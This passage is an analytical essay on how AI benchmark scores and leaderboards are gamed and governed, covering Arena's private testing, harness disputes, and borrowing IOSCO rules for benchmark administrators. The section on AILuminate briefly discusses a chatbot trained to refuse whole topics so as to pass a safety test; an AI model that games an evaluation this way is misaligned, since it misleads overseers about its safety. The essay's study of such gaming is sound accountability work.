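Arena argues that helping a lab find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. This answers much of the complaint about the 43 points, provided that the lab releases the winning version. But it doesn't address fairness between labs. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a lab with weaker models on average can outrank a stronger competitor if it alone can test several versions and choose among them. Also, the "best" model here is the one most popular with Arena's visitors, who may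 not want what a hospital or an accountant wants.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena denied that it had favoured anyone. It pointed out that LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the leaderboard, had publicly posted the rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Any lab could enter as many versions as Arena had room for, and Arena had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, including those for images. Singh and colleagues had reported only four Cohere versions on the main leaderboard, all entered for their experiments. Arena also promised to state explicitly that labs may test several versions, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

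Arena had earlier defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a lab releases. Willison found that answer disappointing, because a lab can see all the private scores before choosing which model to release. Users could also have learned from the unpublished scores how reliably the lab produces good models.

A better part of Arena's defence is that voting continues after the launch. Votes cast after the lab has made its choice can't have influenced it, so they have no selection bias. Adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones halves the bias, and discarding the old votes removes it entirely.

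In its reply, Arena proposed to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the lab had tested more than ten versions at once. The April 2026 policy applies a similar label to any model that a lab tested anonymously before release, but Arena no longer says how many fresh votes are enough. The policy sets no fixed limit on how many versions a lab can test and doesn't require anyone to publish the number. A lab can still withdraw an unreleased model partway through its test.

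### Learning from the visitors

Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a lab training its model to please Arena's visitors. The lab can get material for this training from Arena itself, because developers can keep the requests visitors send to their models, and Arena also shares conversations with labs that test unreleased models.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all requests and Google's 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. But the two open categories in the study add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is over whether models with downloadable weights count as open.

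Labs get more requests if Arena shows their models more often. On each developer's busiest day, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Labs also get more requests by testing more versions. Cohere received 5.9% of requests with one version in the arena and 19.4% with three.

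The requests are useful partly because visitors repeat them. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see what a lab could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, using an AI model as the judge. As a check, they also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

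| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The wins more than doubled while the exam scores fell slightly, so the copies had mainly become better at answering Arena's kind of request. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test without human voters and that its results are not evidence about the live leaderboard. That goes too far, since the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. But nobody has shown how many points such training would add on Arena, or that any particular lab has done it.

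Arena's organisers told The Decoder that if early testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether they are right depends on how closely Arena's visitors resemble everyone else. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which ruled out the long documents that businesses often want a model to read.

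The study also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear (88% to 89% of them did, against 80% of the others). A model that disappears keeps a score based on the requests visitors made while it was shown, but the mix of requests changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a model that was good at Russian but disappeared early would rank too low. Arena has since begun to publish a list of all retired models.

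### Leads too small to trust

The statisticians Yang and Chen (2026) proposed a way to judge a score when nobody outside the lab knows how many versions it tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* calculates the largest number of hidden versions at which a lead would still be statistically convincing. That number depends on how strongly the chance variation in the versions' scores is correlated, so the paper plots it as a curve across assumed correlations.

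Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models by their average score on six fixed tests. The leaderboard contained 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the list. By the usual standard, such a lead should be at least 1.64 times its standard error, but the median lead was only 0.17 times its standard error. Even before Yang and Chen allowed for hidden versions, 391 of the 394 claims lacked statistical support.

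That finding concerns models ranked close together on a crowded list, so a model in tenth place may well be better than one in two-hundredth. It suggests that hidden testing matters mainly for the few leads large enough to be credible, though it doesn't show that anyone tested versions in secret.

First place on that leaderboard was one of them, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. Yang and Chen calculated that the claim would hold with 11 hidden versions, however correlated their scores were. With 27, the number they took from Meta's case, it would hold only if the scores had a correlation of at least 0.69. That threshold rose to 0.85 when they allowed for uncertainty in their other inputs.

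Nobody outside the lab can say whether the correlation is that high. Even for models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the estimate depended on the method. Versions of one small model mostly got the same questions right, so the correlation across all questions was 0.90. But the ranking used an average of whole tests, in which a small mathematics test counted as much as a far larger general one and contributed most of the random variation. The correlation between the versions' average scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the subjects in the general test, rather than single questions, as the units that vary by chance. Depending on the scenario, 27 related versions gave a lab as much advantage as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

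A leaderboard's administrator could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the lab for the number of versions tested and evidence that it chose them before seeing any scores. The administrator could also retest the winner on new questions.

### A code of conduct for labs

Principle 14, IOSCO's code of conduct for submitters, provides a basis for such demands. The table adapts five of its duties to a lab.

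| What IOSCO wants from a submitter | What a lab would do |
|---|---|
| Submit all relevant data | Register every version before its test begins |
| Don't drop out partway | Let each test finish and accept publication of the score |
| Use only inputs that qualify | Name the exact version and confirm that customers get the same one |
| Have managers sign off | Record who approved the entry, preferably someone outside sales and marketing |
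| Confirm compliance every year | Confirm it at every launch |

Singh and colleagues consider a ban on retracting scores after seeing the results the most urgent reform. Such a ban would go further than IOSCO's Principle 14. IOSCO's rule about dropping out concerns banks that leave a panel. It never had to forbid banks to retract individual quotes after seeing the result, because each bank submitted one quote a day and everyone could read it. A lab can make far more attempts than a bank could.

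Labs would object that private testing is useful because a company may not want the world to know that it built twenty poor versions or that a new model is on the way. But the administrator could keep the codenames secret and publish a single line at launch, such as "best of 27 versions, which scored between 1,190 and 1,260". Readers could then allow for the luck involved in picking the best of many scores. If versions never lead to a launch, the administrator could publish their scores after six months.

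Singh and colleagues also suggest limiting how many private versions a lab can test at a time, for example to three. If the versions are equally good, testing three instead of 27 cuts the amount luck is expected to add to the best score from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. But a lab could test nine batches of three in sequence, so the limit would have to cover every version it tries before a given launch, as Singh and colleagues recommend elsewhere in the paper.

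The code would need one change for tests of dangerous abilities. If a safety policy takes effect above a certain score, the code should count the highest score of any version the lab intends to release. Otherwise a lab could test ten versions and report the lowest score, and it would benefit from luck just as much as a lab that reports its highest score on a coding test.

Registration works only if the administrator controls the test. Anyone can download a public benchmark and run it a hundred times without the administrator's knowledge. A lab can also compare versions in-house before it registers one on Arena. This is less serious, because the lab can't take advantage of lucky votes before visitors have voted, although it can identify the version they will like most. A test with secret questions, run by the administrator, gives labs the fewest opportunities to get around registration.

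Arena has less reason than LIBOR's administrator to fear that strict duties would drive submitters away, because it can still rank their models once those models are on public sale. A lab that refused to sign the code would lose early feedback and the conversations that come with it, which labs evidently value. The greater obstacle may be that many of the labs Arena would have to discipline are also its customers.

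### Rules with penalties

One AI benchmark already has rules of this kind. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to requests that invite harmful answers in twelve categories, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Each system gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps the requests behind the official grades secret and provides a separate set for practice.

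*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for taking part. A company that advertises its grade must sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same weights, system prompt and safety features. It must describe any other version as untested. This rule would have covered the Maverick case, and it is stricter than Arena's because it also applies to later changes in the system prompt.

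Another rule discourages techniques that raise a system's grade without making it correspondingly safer. For example, a company may not study the twelve categories and train its chatbot to refuse all questions on those topics. IOSCO's code has no similar rule, because a bank couldn't change its borrowing costs the way a lab can change its model. This rule is the hardest to enforce, since a chatbot that has learned to be careful may give the same answers as one that has learned to pass the test.

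AILuminate's main rules don't require a company to register its attempts or publish all the results, so they do little to prevent a company from making several attempts and reporting only the best score.

MLCommons is much tougher on penalties than IOSCO's code. It checks compliance through technical measures and regular declarations from the companies. It can restrict the use of its trademarks, publicly correct a false claim, and permanently ban a system from the benchmark, even for an accidental violation. Ghosh and colleagues report no case of it taking any of these steps, but their paper introduced the first full version of the benchmark, so there had been little time for one.

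A ban would also test the consortium's independence. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped create AILuminate, one of the project's three chairs was from Google, and companies that sponsored it could have their systems included in the first results. The British Bankers' Association was in a similar position when it had to police its own members' quotes.

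## What to publish and what to keep secret

MLCommons grades chatbots with secret requests so that companies can't prepare answers in advance. Customers who rely on the grade can't see the requests either, so they have to trust that MLCommons chose them well. Administrators of financial benchmarks rarely face this dilemma, because they have no test questions to protect.

Several of IOSCO's principles on data and methods need little change for AI. For a coding benchmark, Principle 6 would require the administrator to show that the tasks are a fair sample of the programming work the score is supposed to represent, and to remove anything that distorts the score, such as a test that rejects correct code. Principle 7 would require actual runs on enough tasks to support a conclusion. Under Principle 11, the administrator would publish how it selects tasks, what it does when a run crashes, and when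 it corrects a score. Principle 9 would require a short explanation with each score. Principle 15 covers the protection of data from outside sources, but in AI the questions need the most protection. Principle 8, which ranks the inputs, needs the most change.

### Ranking the evidence

For a benchmark based on submissions, IOSCO's usual order starts with the submitter's own completed trades. Next come other people's trades in the same market, trades in related markets, firm offers to buy or sell, and finally other information, including expert judgment. A comparable order for AI scores might be:

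1. An outsider runs the model on questions the lab has not seen.
2. An outsider runs the model on public questions.
3. The lab runs the model and keeps full records that an outsider can inspect.
4. The lab announces a number without records.

IOSCO ranks the submitter's own trades first, while this list ranks the lab's own runs last, because a bank's trade has a counterparty who pays real money and keeps a separate record. There is no counterparty when a lab tests its own model. IOSCO wants trades made at "arm's length", on terms that no conflict of interest has influenced, and the closest equivalent in AI is a run by someone with no stake in the score.

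Unseen questions rank above public ones because even an honest outsider can't correct for a leak. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. An outsider who tested it only on the older problems would have truthfully reported a perfect score.

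The case is weaker for ranking an outsider's run on public questions above a lab's well-documented run. A lab can't pick its luckiest attempt when an outsider runs the test, but it may have newer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published for that model's launch in September 2026, reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI wrote, ran and marked the test itself. Even so, the result is a better guide to how the models handle an unfamiliar flaw than an outsider's run on the old ones would be.

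### An outsider with a weak harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Its administrator, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests models itself on unpublished games, so its scores belong at the top of the list. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that ARC Prize's harness made Sol look far worse than it was.

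The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with two settings changed, so that it kept its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of losing them. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. Sol's official score, on the unpublished games, was 7.8%.

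OpenAI's 38.3% ranks low as evidence because the company tested its own model on public games with two settings it had chosen. It was probably the better guide for customers, though, since OpenAI's products use the same settings. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach for every lab to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

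When Astra came out, ARC Prize ran it both ways on the unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

| Effort level | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
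| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The same outsider, testing the same model on the same unseen games, got best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. Ranking the evidence by who ran the test and who had seen the questions can't settle which score is right. That depends on what the benchmark is supposed to represent (Principle 6). ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should cope with the minimal harness, and using the same harness for every lab lets it compare them on equal terms. A buyer, though, wants to know what the model can do with the features that come with it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

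IOSCO lets an administrator prefer a firm offer to an unusual trade, and the administrator of an AI benchmark needs similar freedom to depart from its ranking of evidence if it explains why. But when a lab thinks an outsider's harness is unfair, the best remedy is for the lab to supply its settings and the outsider to run them. The lab might then tune the settings to the benchmark. The administrator can limit this by accepting only settings available to any customer, as OpenAI's two were.

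### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched models in the first days of September 2026, and each published a score on DeepSWE. The benchmark has 113 programming problems in five languages, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%.

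Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these figures, which look like a ranking, did not come from one experiment. The labs tested their own models under conditions they only partly disclosed, and they often copied rival models' scores from leaderboards or from one another's announcements. Marie doesn't object to copying if the lab names its source and the conditions match. But a lab may tune the settings for its new model and then compare it with a rival's older result.

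The same model could therefore get very different scores depending on who reported them. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. For Sol, Anthropic reported 19.6% and Meta reported 46.7%. Marie suspects differences in the version of the test, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring, but the published details don't show which.

On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 68.3% in Meta's and 70.2% in OpenAI's. A footnote helps explain the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores. OpenAI used an offline version of the test with the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

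But readers often miss the footnote. OpenAI's launch table showed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, and a note under the tables disclosed that only Astra had the improved harness. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. With the standard harness for both, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a large improvement. The row also showed 30.2% for Opus 5, and TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness with which that model cleared every level. Under Principle 9, each figure should come with an explanation, and a few words in the table itself, such as "own harness", would have prevented the mistake.

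Some of the figures also changed after publication, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. According to TNW's account of her findings, Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench went from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result OpenAI had obtained at an effort level that customers couldn't buy. A draft for journalists had given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI's stated rule was to report the best score at any effort level.

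Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed when they revise a score. Financial benchmark administrators are already expected, under Principle 11, to publish their procedure for handling errors and revisions.

### What to print beside a score

Publishing the settings behind these disagreements would not reveal any test questions. The table lists what a lab or outside tester could publish with every score. The examples come from OpenAI and ARC Prize, except for the error calculation for DeepSWE.

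| Publish | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Harness and prompt | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Tools | Given a place to run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver for one ARC-AGI-3 game |
| Effort level | With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum |
| Number of attempts | On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing finished software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four |
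| Cost | Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817 and its 62.7% cost $26,098 |
| Error bars | A score of 74% on 113 problems has a standard error of about 4 points |
| Exclusions and substitutions | When Fable 5.1 refused questions on a health benchmark, OpenAI used Opus 5 instead |

For a score of 74% on DeepSWE's 113 problems, the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 113), or 4.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.3-point gap between Astra and Muse Spark. The comparison is a little more precise than this suggests, because models that face the same problems share some of the random error. OpenAI's launch tables had no error bars. According to TNW, two Stanford researchers found that the accompanying safety report also omitted the number of questions in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

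Labs can name the harness product and version they used without publishing the code, which they may consider a commercial secret. Several labs sell their harnesses, so a buyer could repeat the test without seeing the code. Labs can describe other settings in a sentence or two. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* states that its scores come from one attempt per question with default sampling settings unless otherwise noted, and that scores on smaller benchmarks are averaged over several trials.

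ARC Prize publishes its harness code, its settings and the cost of each run, and promises to explain why when it leaves out an effort level. But it doesn't average over repeated runs, so its scores don't show how much results vary by chance. On the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort, and with a single run of each, readers can't tell whether that was chance. Repeating the test is expensive, and ten runs at maximum effort would have cost about $261,000. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in its results cost more, and the results include no explanation for the exception.

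### Public design, hidden questions

Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answers, the marking rule and the formula that combines the marks. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They want administrators to keep the content private and publish the design.

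One possible model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Similarly, the US standards institute NIST tests face recognition software on secret images and publishes reports. Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes everything, which exposes it to contamination. Scale AI reveals little about the questions or design of its SEAL leaderboards, so users have to trust the company.

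AI test questions are harder to protect than exam questions. A student remembers only part of an exam, but a tester who uses a lab's online service sends the lab the full text of every question, and the lab can store that text. For this reason, ARC Prize calls the games it uses for these tests "semi-private". It requires labs to agree not to retain them and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

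ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the public tasks are easier and the gap narrows, the semi-private ones may have leaked. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so a leak of the semi-private ones would widen the gap instead. When outside developers submit a system for verification, ARC Prize accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score only if the two results are within 15 points, so a modest leak could easily go undetected. Under Principle 15, benchmark administrators should similarly corroborate data that come from traders.

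Whether to publish the scoring formula is harder to decide. Truong and colleagues count the formula as content, and they cite economic research in which hiding the weights on different measures made people spread their effort instead of concentrating on the most rewarding measure. Labs might do the same. Under Principle 11, however, the administrator would publish the formula. That seems the better rule for a score that buyers or regulators rely on, because an administrator could quietly change a secret weight to favour a customer.

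### Why administrators invest too little

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of what happens to a benchmark when its questions become public. They start with

score = true quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Bias includes the effects of contamination. Validity measures how well the questions separate the best models, so when it falls, luck plays a larger part in the score. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, and exposure reduces the contribution. If labs have half learned to predict a question, it counts for half as much. From one period to the next,

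new validity = (1 − rate of decay) × old validity + renewal

The paper distinguishes two kinds of openness. Item-level transparency means publishing the live questions, which speeds up the decay. Procedural transparency means publishing how the administrator works, including who governs the benchmark, how it chooses its question writers, how it checks for contamination, and when it drops questions that have become too easy. In the model, procedural transparency makes the administrator more accountable, which improves the renewal.

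Suppose new questions add 20 units of validity to a benchmark each year. If hidden questions lose 20% of their validity a year, the benchmark's total validity settles at 100 units, where the annual loss equals the gain. If publishing the questions raises the annual loss to 50%, the total settles at 40 units.

Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that procedural transparency is beneficial, but they don't test this. Their definition of exposure includes training for a benchmark's format and scoring rule, which a published procedure would help labs do, yet the model leaves out this drawback. Publishing the procedure probably does less harm than publishing the answers, but an administrator could still reasonably describe a benchmark's topics in general terms and withhold the template for its questions.

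The model also explains why private administrators spend too little on good questions. Everyone who uses a score benefits from a better benchmark, but the administrator can charge for only part of that benefit. If α is the share it can collect, it stops spending when

α × value of one more improvement = cost of that improvement

Society would want a benchmark's administrator to keep investing in it until the total value of further spending, to everyone who benefits, only equalled the cost. Suppose another £100,000 of expert questions would be worth £300,000 to buyers, researchers and regulators together. An administrator that can collect a fifth of that value would earn only £60,000, so it won't commission the questions. Esposito and Zhang therefore want public money for benchmarks, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured α, the share of the value that an administrator can collect.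 Secrecy may raise this share, since a company can charge for access to a private test, although its customers are then often the labs.

The paper argues that good question writers are scarce, using data from micro1, a company that recruits and vets professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that difficult work costs more, but it doesn't show that higher-paid workers write better test questions. Micro1 also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells access to such experts.

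### Checking a test that nobody can see

Users of a hidden test need some assurance that the administrator didn't change the questions after seeing the results. In the PeerBench proposal from Wohnig and colleagues, a reviewer who has written questions provides this assurance by publishing a hash of them before each round. A hash is a short code computed from the text. Changing a single character produces a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the questions.

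After the models have answered, the reviewer reveals some of the questions, chosen using a public source of random numbers. Other reviewers check them against the hash and put them to the models again. At the end of the round, which might last a month, the reviewer publishes everything and never uses those questions again. Only models released before the reviewers wrote the questions can take part.

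Say a reviewer misreports a model's answers to 10 out of 200 questions, and the draw reveals 20. There is about a 66% chance that the 20 include at least one of the misreported answers. A mismatch gives the others a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating, because a model can answer differently the second time.

The hash can't show that the questions are good, or that the reviewer didn't pass them to a lab before the round. To guard against these problems, PeerBench relies on reviewers' reputations and on deposits they lose for misconduct. Wohnig and colleagues leave the details of a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work.

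PeerBench also uses up all its questions every round, which would be very expensive if hard questions cost as much as Esposito and Zhang expect. Wohnig and colleagues concede that good tests are hard to devise and suggest that a later version might reveal only some. An administrator could, for example, publish and replace a random tenth of its questions each round. Users could then judge the quality of the questions, but the other nine-tenths would pass through the labs' computers again in the next round.

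## Changing a benchmark without losing comparability

If an administrator replaces a random tenth of a benchmark's questions every month, about 28% of the original questions remain after a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The January and December scores then come from largely different tests with the same name. Repairing faulty questions, switching to a new harness or changing the weights in an index can have the same effect in a single day.

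### A correction that reverses a ranking

Suppose the administrator of a 500-task coding benchmark discovers that the tests for 150 tasks reject correct code. Model A still passes 60 of those tasks because it has memorised the answers that the faulty tests accept, while Model B passes none.

| | Sound tasks passed (of 350) | Broken tasks passed (of 150) | Score on all 500 | Score on the sound 350 |
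|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 240 | 60 | 60.0% | 68.6% |
| Model B | 290 | 0 | 58.0% | 82.9% |

Model A leads by 2 points before the correction and trails by 14 after it, although neither model has changed. The administrator is right to remove the broken tasks, but a company that bought A because it ranked first would want to know that the correction reversed the ranking.

How the administrator looks for faults also affects scores. Removing a task that a model fails always raises that model's score, so checking only the tasks one model fails can only help that model. Removing tasks that a model passes lowers its score. For version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis took the 70 physics questions in a benchmark called CritPt and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose one of those seven solves 54 of the 70, including all 30 easy ones, while a newcomer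 solves 52, including 28 easy ones. The first leads by 77% to 74% on the full set, but both score 60% on the remaining 40. The smaller set leaves more room for improvement but hides a real difference between the two models.

### Review, notice and comment

Under IOSCO's Principle 10, administrators should periodically check whether the thing a benchmark measures has changed so much that the benchmark's design should change too, or has shrunk too much to support a credible benchmark. If the review leads to a material revision, the administrator should publish a summary of the review and the reasons for the revision.

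The work that AI benchmarks represent also changes. When Cognition launched its coding benchmark in June 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argued that models could already write working code, so a test should measure whether a project's maintainers would accept it. An AI version of Principle 10 would add checks for leaked questions, errors and saturation. It would also work better if reviews were triggered by events, such as the best model passing 80%, rather than held on fixed dates.

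Under Principle 12, an administrator revising a benchmark should give advance notice, consult, and publish replies. Its oversight body, rather than the staff who want the change, decides whether a change is material. The consultation should be more extensive for more widely used benchmarks, and the published summary can leave out comments made in confidence.

MSCI, a company whose share indices many investment funds track, followed roughly this sequence when it gave mainland Chinese shares more weight in its emerging markets index. In September 2018 it proposed counting 20% of the shares' eligible market value instead of 5%, and it took comments from investors until February 2019. At the end of that month it announced that it would go ahead, and listed what investors wanted China to improve before any further increase, such as access to hedging instruments. The change took effect in three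 steps, in May, August and November 2019, the last of them fourteen months after the proposal.

Funds needed that time because they had to buy large amounts of Chinese shares to keep matching the index. When an AI leaderboard changes, its users don't have to buy anything. They mainly need time to check whether the new version suits them and to amend any contract or policy that names the old one, which takes weeks rather than a year.

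### What would count as material

The definition of a material change should depend on the change's effect on results rather than its size. An administrator could score the same models on both versions and call the change material if the leading models changed rank, if scores moved by more than a preset amount, or if a model crossed a threshold used in a known contract or policy.

Epoch AI did this kind of calculation for the 16 tasks it leaves out of SWE-bench Verified. Omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 points. But on the benchmark's official leaderboard, omitting them would have lowered GPT-5 mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. A rule based on the number of missing tasks might have required a consultation for a change of 0.1 points.

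| Change | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Tasks added, removed or repaired | Run the same models on both sets |
| New grader | Grade stored answers with both graders |
| New harness | Run models from several labs on both, because a harness may suit some better than others |
| New weights in an index | Recalculate the index from existing scores |

New weights are the easiest change to check, since the administrator only has to recalculate the scores. A new grader is also fairly easy to check if the administrator has kept the models' answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grader models in August and reported slightly higher scores and largely the same rankings, so that change was probably not material.

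A threshold for individual scores can miss a small change that affects many models in the same direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR (2026) corrected its estimates of these horizons in March 2026 by removing a penalty term it had included by mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is well within the uncertainty for any one model, but it lowered older models' horizons by less, so progress looked slower.

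METR was right to fix a mistake without waiting for comments. IOSCO's consultation procedure suits a choice between defensible methods, but an administrator should correct a clear error immediately and announce the correction.

How much a fault matters also depends on which figure the administrator reports. METR (2026) points out that if faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, its method would put every model's 99% time horizon at zero. The same faults would barely affect the 50% horizon.

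### Linking an old version to a new one

Index providers have a standard method for joining two versions of a share index, called chaining. In a simple index, the level is the total value of the companies' shares divided by a number called the divisor. If the shares are worth $1,000 billion and the divisor is 10 billion, the index stands at 100. If the provider then replaces a company worth $50 billion with one worth $150 billion, the total rises to $1,100 billion and the index would jump to 110, although no share price had moved. The provider therefore raises the divisor to 11 billion, which keeps the index at 100. From then on, the index follows the new group of companies.

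Chaining works because investors care about percentage changes and both groups of companies have a market value at the time of the switch. The old company and the new one don't need to have anything else in common.

Exam boards have a harder task, because a mark should represent the same ability every year even though both the questions and the candidates change. They often repeat some old questions, called anchor questions, in the new exam. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60% on the anchors and 62% on the rest, while this year's average 66% and 62%. This year's group seems stronger but scored no higher on the rest, so the new questions must be harder, and the board adjusts the marks upwards. This adjustment, called equating, requires both exams to test the same ability about equally reliably, so a history exam can't be equated with a physics exam.

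The administrator of an AI benchmark has an advantage over an exam board, because the same model can take both versions without learning anything from the first. If three models score 40%, 50% and 60% on the old version and 25%, 35% and 45% on the new, the new version is 15 points harder. An older model that scored 30% on the old version would probably get about 15% on the new one.

This fails for models A and B, for example, because removing the broken tasks raised A's score by 8.6 points and B's by 24.9. No single conversion fits both, and adding the average rise to each old score would still put A ahead.

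Leaked anchor questions also distort a link. If newer models have seen the anchors in training and older ones haven't, the newer models look stronger than they are, and the administrator wrongly concludes that the fresh questions are too hard.

A chained AI index could show that models keep improving even as the administrator replaces exam questions with office tasks. But a contract or safety policy that sets a threshold of 80% needs equating, because 80% has to represent the same ability next year as it does now.

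Rankings are a poor check on whether such levels have stayed the same. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on a common quality scale, then estimated that the price of AI of a given quality was falling by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the models' ranking, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, because the distances between models had changed.

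### Eight versions since June

Artificial Analysis issued eight versions of its Intelligence Index, including minor ones, between June and November 2026. According to the changelog on its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, it published its test of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, announced version 4.2 of the index on September 4, and followed with version 4.3 on September 7.

Artificial Analysis said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait for version 5. It told users version 5 was coming but gave no date or new weights. Version 5 arrived seven weeks later, with two tests added, three upgraded and three removed. The company did not mention consulting users in either announcement. Changing an index the day after testing a major new model invites suspicion even if the timing is innocent, and a published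 timetable would have prevented that.

Because of these revisions, old and new index scores cannot be compared directly. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3, according to Aigazine, and 51 on version 4, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis deliberately made the new scale harder. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August 2026, and its successor, Opus 5.5, led with 58 in October, which would look like a decline in AI capability to anyone who compared the two scores directly.

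The revision also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets others download it) from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. Policymakers who use such gaps to judge how quickly open models are catching up could easily mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models.

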